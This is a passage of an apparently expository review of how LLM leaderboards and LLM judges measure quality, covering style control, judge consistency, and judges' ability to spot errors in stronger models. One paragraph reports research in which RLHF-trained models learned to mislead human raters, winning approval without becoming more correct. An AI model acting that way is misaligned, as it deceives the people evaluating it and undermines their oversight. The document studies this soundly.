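| Judge | Share of variation in verdicts that the five criteria don't explain |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
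| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–90% |

The last figure may be partly due to a technical fault. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-R1-32B gave ratings that the software couldn't read between 13% and 17% of the time in the first two settings, and the software recorded those as "no preference". GPT-4o-mini gave unreadable ratings less than 0.1% of the time.

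There are at least two other explanations for the high correlations. One is a *halo effect*, in which a judge forms a general impression of an answer and lets it affect every rating. The judges gave all six ratings in a single reply, which would encourage this. Feuer and colleagues therefore also had them rate one criterion at a time. The ratings changed a lot, but the models stayed in much the same order, so the single reply can't be the whole explanation. But a judge's general impression could still affect its rating when it is asked only about correctness.

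The qualities may also really go together in these models. One set included GPT-4, several versions of Llama 3 8B, and OPT-125M, a 2022 model with 125 million parameters. OPT-125M probably writes worse answers than GPT-4 by almost any criterion. Suppose correctness and style each equal general ability plus a separate part with a variance of 1. If general ability has a variance of 16, the correlation between correctness and style is 16/17, or 0.94. In a narrower group, where the variance of ability is 1, the correlation is 0.50, even though the judge is equally good at separating the two qualities in both cases.

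On a leaderboard that spans many sizes, a single rating could rank models well across the whole list because good models tend to be good at everything. It could still rank them badly within a size band, where one model may be more accurate and another may write better. Checking this would require repeating the analysis within each band, which is a test of configural invariance. No published study appears to have done so.

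Feuer and colleagues also object to converting the judges' ratings to Elo scores. When they did so, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variation in the overall score. They argue that the conversion hides how incoherent the individual verdicts were.

Averaging should produce some of that tidiness. The random error in an average of 500 verdicts is about 22 times smaller than in a single verdict, but averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for a certain tone. The regression may also have had very little data. The set with OPT-125M contained only a dozen models, and with one score per model, five predictors made of random numbers would explain nearly half of the variation by chance. So a figure of 99.8% is weak evidence that the judges follow their criteria, and equally weak evidence that Elo scores hide a serious problem.

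### Separating size from ability in benchmark scores

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that if good models are good at everything, the single quality behind their benchmark scores might be little more than size. The paper uses the accuracy of 4,395 open models on 19 sets of multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, so it involves no votes and no judge.

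Kearns first fitted an ordinary factor model to the scores. One factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Kearns concludes that this factor is a proxy for parameter count that earlier researchers had mistaken for general ability.

The proposed alternative, the *structured capabilities model*, includes parameter count explicitly:

ability = w × log(parameters) + remainder

Each model has five abilities, and w is how strongly an ability grows with size. Task scores depend on these abilities plus an error for each task. Two large factors replace the dominant one and account for 41% and 36% of the shared variation. A third accounts for 14%.

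The conclusion that the dominant factor was only size is stronger than the evidence supports. Parameter count explained less than half (47%) of the variation in that factor. We would also expect a true measure of ability to correlate somewhat with size, since larger models are usually better.

Besides adding parameter count, Kearns converted accuracy to a form of log-odds, because percentages bunch together near the floor and ceiling, as win rates do. A version with this conversion but without parameter count had nearly the same three main factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. So adding parameter count didn't break up the dominant factor, which may have come more from using raw percentages than from confusing size with ability.

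Including parameter count improved two standard measures that balance fit against complexity, but made the absolute fit slightly worse. Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. The structured model had a smaller error than another method on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the average improvement could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

The three main factors may be more useful here. The first grows earliest as models get larger and covers counting objects and reading tables. The second comes later and covers sarcasm, wordplay and judgments about causes. The third appears mostly in the largest models and involves keeping track of objects or events over many steps. If this pattern is right, a gap in average score between two small models would mainly reflect simple tasks like counting, while the same gap between two large models would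 depend more on long chains of reasoning. Something similar could happen with votes, but multiple-choice questions can't show whether it does, because style doesn't affect their scores.

### The case for a single number

Defenders of leaderboards can reply that every statistical model simplifies, and that a single strength score per language model predicts votes well enough to rank them. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, adding four to six parameters roughly halved the error in the odds between related language models but barely changed the leaderboard order. More elaborate statistical models that allow circular preferences (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A) predicted new votes almost no better.

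Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, explain why an inconsistent judge can still produce a good ranking. If two candidates are almost equal, the Bradley-Terry model gives each a nearly even chance of winning, so a reversed verdict matters little. If the candidates are far apart, a reversed verdict is strong evidence of a mistake. Brocai and Becker tested six small judge models on 200 school texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they were to understand, and on 200 graded student essays. A judge's consistency on pairs that were far apart correlated at 0.90 with the accuracy of its ranking, compared with only 0.25 for close pairs.

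Gemma 3 4B was an extreme case, keeping its verdict on the school texts only 22% of the time when the order was swapped, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4 nano. But its ranking correlated with the teachers' at 0.68, almost the same as GPT-5.4 nano's 0.69. Small and large language models are often far apart in strength, so a leaderboard may well put them in the right order even with a fairly erratic judge. However, Brocai and Becker ranked pieces of writing and haven't tested this on language models.

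A sharper criticism of single rankings is that people want different things. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages and found that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, because someone else voted the opposite way on the same pair of models. That much cancellation doesn't by itself undermine a single ranking. If one model beats another 64 times out of 100, its 36 losses cancel 36 of its wins, which makes 72 cancelled votes, and the Bradley-Terry model can easily fit a 64% win rate.

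Grok-4 is among the top five models overall but comes last for Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. But the analysis includes language groups with as few as 50 votes, less than one per model, so chance alone can produce extreme rankings. Larger samples could show whether the gap between small and large models depends on the language of the prompt. If it does, a single rating cannot describe a model's strength for all users.

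The defence is strongest when the goal is to predict which answer people will choose, but it doesn't establish what their choices measure. Brocai and Becker similarly point out that the teachers' ratings of how easy a text is in their data don't test whether pupils understand it. In the earlier example of a judge whose rule never changes, a single strength score for each model fits the votes perfectly, even though a lead among small models reflects different qualities from a lead among large ones.

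## Style and substance in what judges prefer

Researchers have to measure presentation separately to find out whether a lead reflects accuracy in one range of model sizes and presentation in another. Style can be defined as whatever a writer can change while making the same claims, but this definition is hard to apply.

### Hard cases

A word count can't distinguish differences in style from differences in substance. Suppose someone asks how to reset a router, and one answer is to hold the button down for ten seconds. A second answer gives the same instruction and adds that this will erase the Wi-Fi password. The extra sentence makes the answer longer, but it also makes a new claim, so the two answers differ in substance. A third answer might be just as long as the second because it opens by praising the question, which is a difference in style.

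Extra length seems to matter most when answers are short and so more likely to be incomplete. On Compar:IA, the French voting site, Zilinskas and colleagues found that one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 45% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6% among longer ones. Voters may care more about completeness than length, but they may also get tired of reading.

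A comparison of four phone contracts can present the same twelve facts in a paragraph or a table, so the table is purely style by the definition, even though it is much easier to use. An evaluator would want to count that advantage when measuring helpfulness but not when measuring correctness. If the user asked for a table, providing one is part of the task.

Hedging can look like a matter of style even when it changes the substance of an answer. "This mole is harmless" and "this mole is probably harmless" differ by one word, but someone who reads the second is more likely to see a doctor. Liu (2026), in a blog analysis of Arena votes, groups hedging with flattery as a feature of tone. Adjusting scores for hedging could remove credit that a model earned by expressing uncertainty.

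A difference between two versions can be treated as style if a reader who trusted both would end up believing and doing the same things. Praise for the question is style by this test, while the hedge and the warning about the password are substance. The table is borderline because a reader might pick the wrong contract if a dense paragraph replaced it.

Leaderboards can't apply this test to every answer, so they count features that a program can measure and adjust the scores for those.

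### Length control on AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval made one of the first such adjustments, in 2024, after the experiment in which GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against itself depended on how much it wrote. Dubois and colleagues fitted this regression to the judge's verdicts:

log-odds that the candidate wins = strength gap + φ × tanh(d/σ) + prompt term

Here d is the length of the candidate's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and σ is the standard deviation of those differences. The tanh function reaches 0.76 at one standard deviation and 0.96 at two, and never exceeds 1, so a very long answer gets little more credit for its length than a long one. The prompt term allows the gap between the two models to vary with the difficulty of the instruction.

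Dubois and colleagues calculate the adjusted win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the predicted probabilities over all the instructions. This estimates how often the candidate would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. After the adjustment, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against itself ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%, a spread of about 10 percentage points instead of 41. The correlation with Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98, which suggests that length had influenced the model judge more than it influenced Arena's voters.

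### Style control on Arena

Arena's version, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced later in 2024, covers length, headers, bold text and lists. It begins with the difference between the two answers, divided by their total. If answer A has 600 tokens and answer B has 200, the length difference is

(600 − 200) / (600 + 200) = 0.5

Dividing the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers makes it proportional. A difference of 20 tokens gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40.

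The next step puts all four features on a common scale by dividing each difference by its standard deviation across battles. If that were 0.25 for length, answer A would be two units longer than answer B. The four results then enter the Bradley-Terry regression:

logit P(A beats B) = θ_A − θ_B + β₁ × length + β₂ × headers + β₃ × bold + β₄ × lists

A computer estimates the strengths and the four style coefficients together, and the leaderboard shows only the strengths.

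In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added tone and emojis to the regression. The table gives their coefficients beside the earlier ones.

| Feature | 2024, length left out | 2024, all four features | 2025, with tone and emojis added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | – | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.014 |

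The length coefficient of 0.249 means that, if two models are otherwise equal, an answer one unit longer than its rival wins about 56% of the time. One extra unit of lists raises the win rate only from 50% to 51%. Lists appear to matter much more when the regression leaves out length, because answers with lists also tend to be longer.

The adjustment for length alone lowers a model's score by about 43 Elo points if its answers are typically one unit longer than its opponents'.

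Arena's leaderboard has applied style control by default since May 2025, according to Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *RSI Arena*. Arena also publishes its past text, vision, search and document rankings with and without style control.

### Did small models fall furthest?

In 2024, LMSYS listed how the ranks of 20 leading models changed when it adjusted for style. Five had been tied for sixth. After the adjustment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to 4th and Llama 3.1 405B stayed 6th, while Gemini 1.5 Flash fell to 9th, GPT-4o-mini to 11th and Grok-2-mini to 18th. Judging by their names, the three that fell were the smallest of the five.

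Comparing models from the same company gives a similar picture.

| Company | Larger model | Rank before and after | Lighter model | Rank before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 7 → 6 | GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 |
| xAI | Grok-2 | 2 → 5 | Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro (late August 2024) | 2 → 2 | Gemini 1.5 Flash (late August 2024) | 6 → 9 |

Grok-2-mini fell the most of all 20 models, but a larger model, an April 2024 preview of Gemini 1.5 Pro, fell the second most, from 11th to 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose the most, from 16th to 10th.

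This is weak evidence about small models in general, because the companies had not disclosed the sizes of the lighter models and the list covers only the top 20. A light model that ranks that high is likely to have an advantage besides raw ability, such as an appealing style, and small models with dull formatting would not have made the list.

Compar:IA's votes cover a wider range of models and show no clear pattern by model size. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for formatting, Mistral Small fell from 9th to 33rd and Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th. Qwen3 8B fell 22 places and the much larger gpt-oss-120b fell 19, while the lightweight o4-mini rose 13. A company's house style seems to explain these changes better than model size does.

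A fall in rank doesn't show that voters gave style more weight when they judged that model. The regression applies the same coefficients to every model, so a model falls because it uses more of the measured features than its rivals. In the French data, the correlation between a model's average formatting and its change in rating was −0.98. Grok-2-mini's fall is therefore evidence of how it wrote, but not of whether an extra heading wins more votes for a small model than for a large one.

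### Tone and waiting time

Chen and colleagues measured tone by having Gemini 2.0 Flash sort each model's side of a conversation into one of five categories, from very negative to very positive. In their regression, very positive answers had a coefficient of 0.029 and neutral ones −0.026. Emojis had almost no effect, at −0.004. When the regression included these features, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose.

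The effect looks larger in the raw results, where very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These figures don't control for which models wrote the answers, so a strong model that happened to write very positive answers would raise them.

Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues think this is because some users ask a model to make fun of them. A polite reply to "roast me" doesn't do what the user asked, so in that case the tone is part of the substance.

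On Showdown, a leaderboard run by the data-labelling company Scale AI, people who are already chatting with one model compare its next reply with another model's. The leaderboard's regression adjusts for each reply's length and formatting, and for how long it took to load, which isn't part of the answer itself (*SEAL Showdown Technical Report*, 2025).

People preferred the slower reply, other things being equal. Scale AI suggests that people may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but warns that some unmeasured difference could explain the preference. Longer replies also won much more often. A reply 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%.

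The choice of adjustment changed the rankings of Gemini 2.5 Pro and the lighter, faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ranked 1st and 5th, respectively, without any adjustment, 2nd and 3rd after adjusting for loading time alone, and 4th and 10th after adjusting for length alone. With all three adjustments, they ranked 4th and 8th.

Adjusting for loading time is risky in a study of model size. Large models often take longer to answer, so the adjustment could remove part of a real difference in quality between large and small models.

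### Bias or quality?

Suppose voters care only about content, and models write longer answers when they include more content. Longer answers will win more often, so the regression will give length a positive coefficient. The adjustment will then penalise any model whose answers regularly contain more content than its opponents' answers.

If voters instead like long answers for their own sake, and a developer trains a model to pad its answers, the regression again gives length a positive coefficient. In this case the adjustment correctly lowers the model's score, and leaving it out would reward the padding. The votes can be the same under both explanations.

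Estimating a separate strength for each model helps separate style from quality, because it accounts for better models' tendency to use more formatting. In the French data, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 29% higher odds of winning before Zilinskas and colleagues controlled for which model wrote each answer, and 11% higher odds afterwards. But if a model writes longer, better-organised answers on subjects it handles well, the style coefficients will still partly reflect quality. LMSYS gives the example of an explained chain of reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

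If style control mostly removed bias, adjusted rankings should agree better than raw rankings do with tests of ability that don't use votes. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven such tests. The broadest, an index from the research group Epoch AI, covered 38 of their models. Its correlation was 0.72 with the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.64 after also adjusting for length and language. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven tests, but none of these changes was clearly distinguishable from chance.

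*RSI Arena* has a similar result. Huang and colleagues had ten AI agents each train a chat model from the same NVIDIA base model, which has about 30 billion parameters. Visitors then compared the ten models with each other and with NVIDIA's own chat version. The correlation between benchmark results and human ratings was 0.73 without style control and 0.72 with it. These figures show no improvement from style control, but ten models are too few to rule out a modest one.

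The second round of that study shows why length is hard to classify as style or substance. Each agent received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. The model built by the agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a median answer of only 61 tokens, or a few sentences. After seeing the votes, the agent raised the median to 508 tokens. Even with style control, the model's rating went from 207 points below NVIDIA's version to 35 below.

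If style control had fully removed the reward for length, padding alone would not have produced that gain. The original answers were so short that many probably left out something useful, so the longer ones may actually have been better. Style control's four simple features may also miss some of what voters like about longer answers. Across the ten models, gains in rating had no clear relationship with gains on benchmarks, so either explanation is possible.

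Some developers tune models for votes. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that the experimental Llama 4 Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", which Arena said Meta should have made clearer. Maverick is a very large model, so such tuning isn't limited to small models that lack other strengths.

Style control offers only partial protection because developers can tune features that it doesn't measure. Arena's original four features, for instance, left out tone. In the French data, each standard deviation increase in vocabulary variety was associated with 17% higher odds of winning, a stronger association than for bold text, and a standard formatting adjustment doesn't account for it. That association might partly reflect better content, such as more precise technical terms, which again makes style hard to separate from substance.

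Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing raw and adjusted rankings side by side. This is sensible because the difference shows how much a model's position depends on the measured features. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. These changes matter to anyone choosing between the two models, although the rankings can't show how much of the change is deserved.

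### One coefficient for every model

Using style control to make small and large models comparable assumes part of the answer to whether preference evaluations measure the same thing in both. Arena's regression applies one length coefficient to all models, so the adjustment is fair across size bands only if an extra unit of length has the same effect on votes in each band.

Suppose the true length coefficient is 0.1 among small models and 0.4 among large ones, and the regression finds a pooled value of 0.25. If two small models are equal in substance but one writes answers that are one unit longer, the adjustment should lower that model's strength by 0.1. It lowers it by 0.25 instead, which leaves the model 0.15, or about 26 Elo points, below its equal. If two large models differ in the same way, the adjustment should be 0.4 but is still 0.25, so the wordier model ends up about 26 points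 ahead. The leaderboard would therefore correct too much for length in small models and too little in large ones.

Style coefficients do vary by task. Arena noticed in August 2025 that style affected preferences differently when answers were based on web searches, and it switched that leaderboard's default back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model while it investigated. In *Search Arena* (2025), length had a statistically significant effect for every kind of request, but the effect was smallest for factual lookups.

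The association between formatting and winning also varies within the French votes. One standard deviation of extra bold text was associated with 30% higher odds of winning when people voted after a single exchange, but 7% higher odds when they voted after several. Users choose whether to continue a conversation, so this difference may reflect who continues and why. Code blocks were associated with 13% higher odds of winning on coding requests and 6% lower odds on writing requests. If small models receive different requests from large ones, or write shorter answers, differences like these could make the style coefficients vary by model size without voters applying a separate rule to small models.

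This problem affects AlpacaEval's method less because it estimates a separate length coefficient, φ, for each candidate. Comparing those coefficients across open models of known size would be an easy first test. However, the results would apply only to AlpacaEval's judge, and each coefficient is estimated from only 805 prompts.

### Does style count for more at one size?

No published study appears to report style coefficients by model size. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports them by prompt type and by date, and finds them fairly stable over time. Zilinskas and colleagues come closer to a comparison by size by comparing models with high and low ratings, but their results are mixed. Bold text and headers showed the small differences described earlier, while more list items were associated with 14% higher odds of winning in the bottom tier and 5% lower odds in the top tier.

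*RSI Arena* provides coefficients for only one model size, since all 11 of its chat models come from the same 30-billion-parameter base. Its coefficient for lists was 0.29 in the first round and 0.22 in the second, both higher than the 0.031 that Arena published in 2024, even allowing for chance. But the voters, questions and year were also different, so the gap may have nothing to do with model size.

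Results also differed between the two rounds, although the models were the same size in both. The coefficient for length rose from 0.17 to 0.39, while the one for bold text fell from 0.22 to about zero. Each change is about 1.7 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. With this few votes, a study comparing one small band with one large band could easily mistake such a change for an effect of model size.

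Liu's analysis groups about 98,000 Arena votes by how far apart the two models are in overall win rate. The coefficient for word count was 0.14 in close contests, down from 0.58. But this regression, unlike Arena's, doesn't estimate each model's strength separately. In a contest between a leading model and a 7B one, the leading model usually writes more and usually wins, so the word-count coefficient includes some of the effect of ability. It would therefore be larger in lopsided contests even if voters always cared equally about length. Close contests also include both pairs of weak models and pairs of strong ones, so the comparison doesn't show whether the effect of length depends on model size.

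The best-known evidence that style can win votes for small models comes from *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, in which Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Yet on tests of knowledge and coding, the imitators closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that their training data covered well. The imitators had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style much better than its facts. Starting from a larger model helped more than adding imitation data.

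The study mainly shows that voters can miss differences in correctness when both answers look equally professional. It didn't test whether votes reflect style for small models and correctness for large ones. It compared small models with one much stronger model, and didn't measure how much the same change in style affected votes at each model size.

Voters gave too little weight to correctness, and style control wouldn't have fixed this. If the answers of a model trained to imitate ChatGPT match ChatGPT's in length and formatting, the style differences are all zero and the adjustment changes nothing. The only way to measure the problem is to check the answers. Many of today's small models are distilled, so a new comparison of small and large models could have the same problem, although today's small models are also far more accurate than those of 2023.

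LMArena's release of about 140,000 conversations includes the length and formatting counts for each answer, and LMArena has published its code for style control. Fitting the size-by-style regression to the open models would therefore mainly require adding each model's size.

There may be enough votes to detect a large difference between size bands in the effect of length. In the first round of *RSI Arena*, 795 votes gave the length coefficient a standard error of about 0.10. If other votes are equally informative, 10,000 in each of two size bands would reduce the standard error of the difference between bands to about 0.04. That would give a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.12, roughly half of Arena's coefficient for length.

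## How the judge's own ability changes what it measures

The crowd workers who rated the ChatGPT imitators overrated them because a confident mistake is hard to spot without checking it, not because they applied a special rule to small models. A judge's limited ability could make votes reflect different qualities in small and large models, even if the judge can't see a model's size and applies the same rule to every model.

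Suppose a judge compares two answers about a tax deadline. If it knows the deadline, it will choose the answer with the right date, even if the other one is better written. If it doesn't, it will choose the better-written answer. If the judge could check most answers from small models but few from large ones, its votes would mostly reflect correctness among small models and appearance among large ones.

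The argument depends on five premises:

- A judge that can tell which answer is correct prefers that answer.
- A judge that can't tell goes by appearance.
- Errors are harder to spot in answers from better models.
- Answers to harder prompts are harder to check.
- Large models are usually better, and evaluators choose harder prompts as models improve.

The judge must also improve more slowly than the candidates. If all these conditions hold, correctness decides fewer comparisons among large models. In the factor model described earlier, correctness would then have a lower loading in the large band, so metric invariance would fail.

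### How well the premises hold up

The best evidence concerns errors in stronger models' answers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models, most with between 2 and 72 billion parameters, solve problems in maths, general knowledge and logic. Each model then marked all the models' answers as correct or incorrect without seeing the correct solutions. To compare models fairly, the researchers analysed wrong answers only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

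Nearly all the judges showed the same pattern, so favouritism toward another Qwen model can't be the main explanation. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models often contradict themselves, which makes their errors easier to detect. A strong model is more likely to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

These judges marked one answer at a time, but a calculation shows what could happen with pairs. Suppose a judge compares a correct answer with a wrong one. It accepts 95% of correct answers, and picks the better-looking answer whenever it accepts both or rejects both. It would decide by appearance in 34% of comparisons if it catches 68% of errors, and in 80% if it catches 17%. Real judges may do better, because seeing two different answers side by side is a hint that one is wrong.

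Large models could also get an undeserved advantage. If a small and a large model both answer wrongly, the same judge would reject the small model's answer and accept the large model's 56% of the time, and do the reverse 5% of the time. Two equally accurate models would then have different win rates, which violates scalar invariance if the evaluation is meant to measure correctness. However, an answer with one subtle error may be more useful than one that contradicts itself, so some of the advantage could be fair.

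*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on pairs of answers in which one was correct and the other wasn't. GPT-4o wrote both answers in 350 of the pairs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model at the time, wrote both in another 270. All five judges did worse on Claude's pairs, and Claude's own accuracy fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. A verdict that changed with the order of the answers counted as wrong, so a judge that guessed afresh each time would score about 25%. Claude could not have favored its own answers over another model's, because both answers in a pair came from the same model. The two sets contain different questions, so harder questions may account for part of the drop.

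Zhou and colleagues found that judges rejected more correct answers as problems got harder, but didn't consistently accept more wrong ones. The judges often worked out their own answer and compared it with the candidate's. In one group of hard problems, 39% of the wrongly rejected answers involved a mistake in the judge's own solution. Arena-Hard's instructions to its judge call for the same method. A large model that solves a problem correctly could therefore lose to a small model that makes the same mistake as the judge, because of the judge's error rather than the appearance of the answers.

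Judges tend to pick the correct answer when they can solve the problem themselves. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions in Tan and colleagues' main set and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, and three other models also scored similarly on the two tasks. But the relationship depends on the subject. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% of the coding problems but judged only 64% of the coding pairs correctly, while GPT-4o was better at judging maths answers than at solving maths problems. A judge's choices may therefore stop reflecting correctness much sooner in one subject than in another.

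The evidence that judges who can't check an answer go by its appearance is less direct. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, trained simple programs to predict human votes on MT-Bench from surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. The best program predicted 67.4% of the votes correctly, compared with 50% for a coin toss. But good answers may also look different from bad ones, so surface features could partly predict the votes of someone who checked every fact.

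Nobody appears to have tested the whole argument by measuring how much correctness affects votes in each range of model sizes. Style could also matter more among large models even if the judge makes no mistakes. Tan and colleagues propose that a judge should consider style only if both answers follow the instructions and are correct. If large models get nearly every prompt right, a perfect judge applying this rule would decide most of their comparisons on style.

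### Have judges kept up?

The judges in these studies are old models. As of September 2026, *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists Kimi-K3 at 93.5% on JudgeBench. Even the small Qwen3.5-4B gets 81.2%, about the same as the best model in Tan and colleagues' original table.

However, the answers in JudgeBench's main set come from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. High scores show that today's judges can check an older candidate's answers. A fixed set of old answers can't test the argument, which is about judges and candidates from the same period.

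A judge that is stronger than the candidate isn't always reliable either. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), GPT-5 graded 48 proofs that a weaker model, GPT-OSS, had written for two hard olympiad problems. All 48 had serious errors. GPT-5 rejected 41 of them, an accuracy of about 85%, but accepted the other seven despite their errors.

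A better judge helps most on problems of medium difficulty. On those problems, Zhou and colleagues found that marking accuracy rose steadily with the judge's own ability. On hard maths problems, accuracy levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o also had less of an advantage over the small Qwen2.5-7B when the answers came from strong models, because both missed most of the errors in those answers.

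### Human voters

People can't check everything either. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared models' answers before and after training that rewards answers people are likely to approve of. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. People also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their error rate rose from 31% to 46% on programming tasks and from 43% to 58%, worse than chance, on one set of questions.

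Each model stayed the same size, so the difference came from training. This kind of training is common for both small and large models. If it makes errors harder to spot, a study that compares lightly trained small models with heavily trained large ones could mistake an effect of training for an effect of size.

Arena's voters write their own prompts and often know the subject, which gives them an advantage over hired evaluators. But people also ask questions because they don't know the answer. A programmer can run the code a model writes, while someone asking about an unfamiliar illness may have only the tone of the answer to judge by. The share of votes that reflect correctness therefore depends on the voters and their questions, as well as on the models.

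### Ignoring irrelevant changes and noticing relevant ones

Most tests of judges change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the answers, and check that the verdict stays the same. Chen and colleagues also tested whether the verdict changes when it should. They had judges decide whether a sentence about a scientific finding overstated the evidence.

Some edits made the claim too strong, for example by changing "this basin" to "all basins" or by deleting "may". Others changed only the formatting, the tone or the order of the clauses. Three people who didn't know which version was the original decided which edits changed the claim. This left 246 edits that should affect the verdict and 96 that shouldn't. The researchers asked seven model judges for a numerical grade and chose each judge's pass mark so that at least 90% of its verdicts stayed the same after the irrelevant edits.

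On average, the judges kept the same verdict after 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the relevant ones. Chen and colleagues call the first rate *invariance* and the second *sensitivity*. (Measurement invariance is a different idea that concerns groups of candidates.)

A high score on either invariance or sensitivity does not limit the score on the other. A judge that gave every sentence the same verdict would have 100% invariance and 0% sensitivity, while one that reversed its verdict after any edit would have 0% invariance and 100% sensitivity. Because the two percentages come from separate sets of edits, Chen and colleagues could prove that every combination is possible. Among the judges they tested, Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had almost the same invariance, at 98% and 97%, but their sensitivity was 9% and 41%.

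Evidence that a judge resists length or position bias therefore doesn't show that it detects errors. Judges were especially bad at detecting the removal of a hedge, changing their verdict after 21% of those edits, compared with 44.5% of edits that changed a word like "some" to "all". Such a judge might well rate "this mole is harmless" and "this mole is probably harmless" as equally good answers.

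The figures come from one narrow task, in which judges graded single sentences instead of choosing between full answers. Most of the judges were small, fast models. A judge that fails to detect overclaiming in science may still detect a bug in a program. The 94.5% also leaves out length, the best-known style effect. Chen and colleagues had to drop the edits that made sentences longer because their three annotators couldn't agree on whether the extra words changed the claim.

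They didn't compare sentences from small and large models. The study design described earlier would, because it adds both a change of style and a factual error to answers from each size band. If judges noticed the errors less often in large models' answers but still ignored most changes of style, that would support the argument about limited judges.

### Similar totals from different verdicts

A judge's total can stay stable even when its individual verdicts change. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare GPT-4.1 mini's and o3-mini's answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts several times. Yorke kept the answers, instructions and judge version the same and used the setting that is supposed to minimise randomness.

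The total score moved by about one point out of 100 between runs, but the result (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of prompts. Most of these changes were into or out of a tie, and only 2.0% of prompts switched from one winner to the other. The changes mostly cancelled out, with 56 prompts moving toward GPT-4.1 mini and 49 toward o3-mini between the first two runs. Even the small changes in the total moved GPT-4.1 mini from 11th to 7th and back to 11th out of 28 models over three runs, because the models ranked near it had very similar scores.

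When the judge is replaced, the change in the total is a poor guide to how many outcomes change. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the total by only 0.18 points but changed 38.3% of the outcomes, about twice as many as rerunning GPT-4.1 did. The winner switched on 7.9% of prompts. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, slightly fewer outcomes changed (35.0%), but the total fell by four points.

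Yorke also told GPT-4.1 to put accuracy ahead of helpfulness. This changed 26.9% of outcomes, 6.7 percentage points more than rerunning the same instructions did, but the total score moved by only half a point, which could be chance. Two judges with different priorities can therefore give a model nearly the same score.

These rates would probably be lower for most pairs of models, because Yorke chose two models with nearly equal scores. When GPT-4.1 had called an exact tie, the outcome changed in 43% of reruns, compared with about 5% when it had a clear preference. Yorke also ran each replacement judge only once and had almost no answers with a known correct verdict.

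The judge's inconsistency on close calls matters when comparing model sizes because close calls may be more common in one size band than in the other. Random changes in the verdicts weaken the estimated effects of both style and correctness. If the large models were more evenly matched, correctness could seem to matter less among them only because the judge was less consistent. Repeating some of the judgments in each band would show how much of the difference comes from this inconsistency.

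### Larger and newer judges

Changing the judge can improve some verdicts but not others. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compares four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive versions of MiniMax M2 on four sets of human judgments or known answers. The table shows how often the smallest and largest Qwen3 judges gave the expected verdict.

| Test | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | Best judge tested |
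|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (which answer follows the instruction) | 46.3% | 67.8% | 90.0% |
| PandaLM (which answer people preferred) | 77.9% | 76.9% | 85.7% |
| Arena sample (which answer the voter preferred) | 62.5% | 68.8% | 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict (grading one technical answer) | 59.5% | 53.0% | 68.0% |

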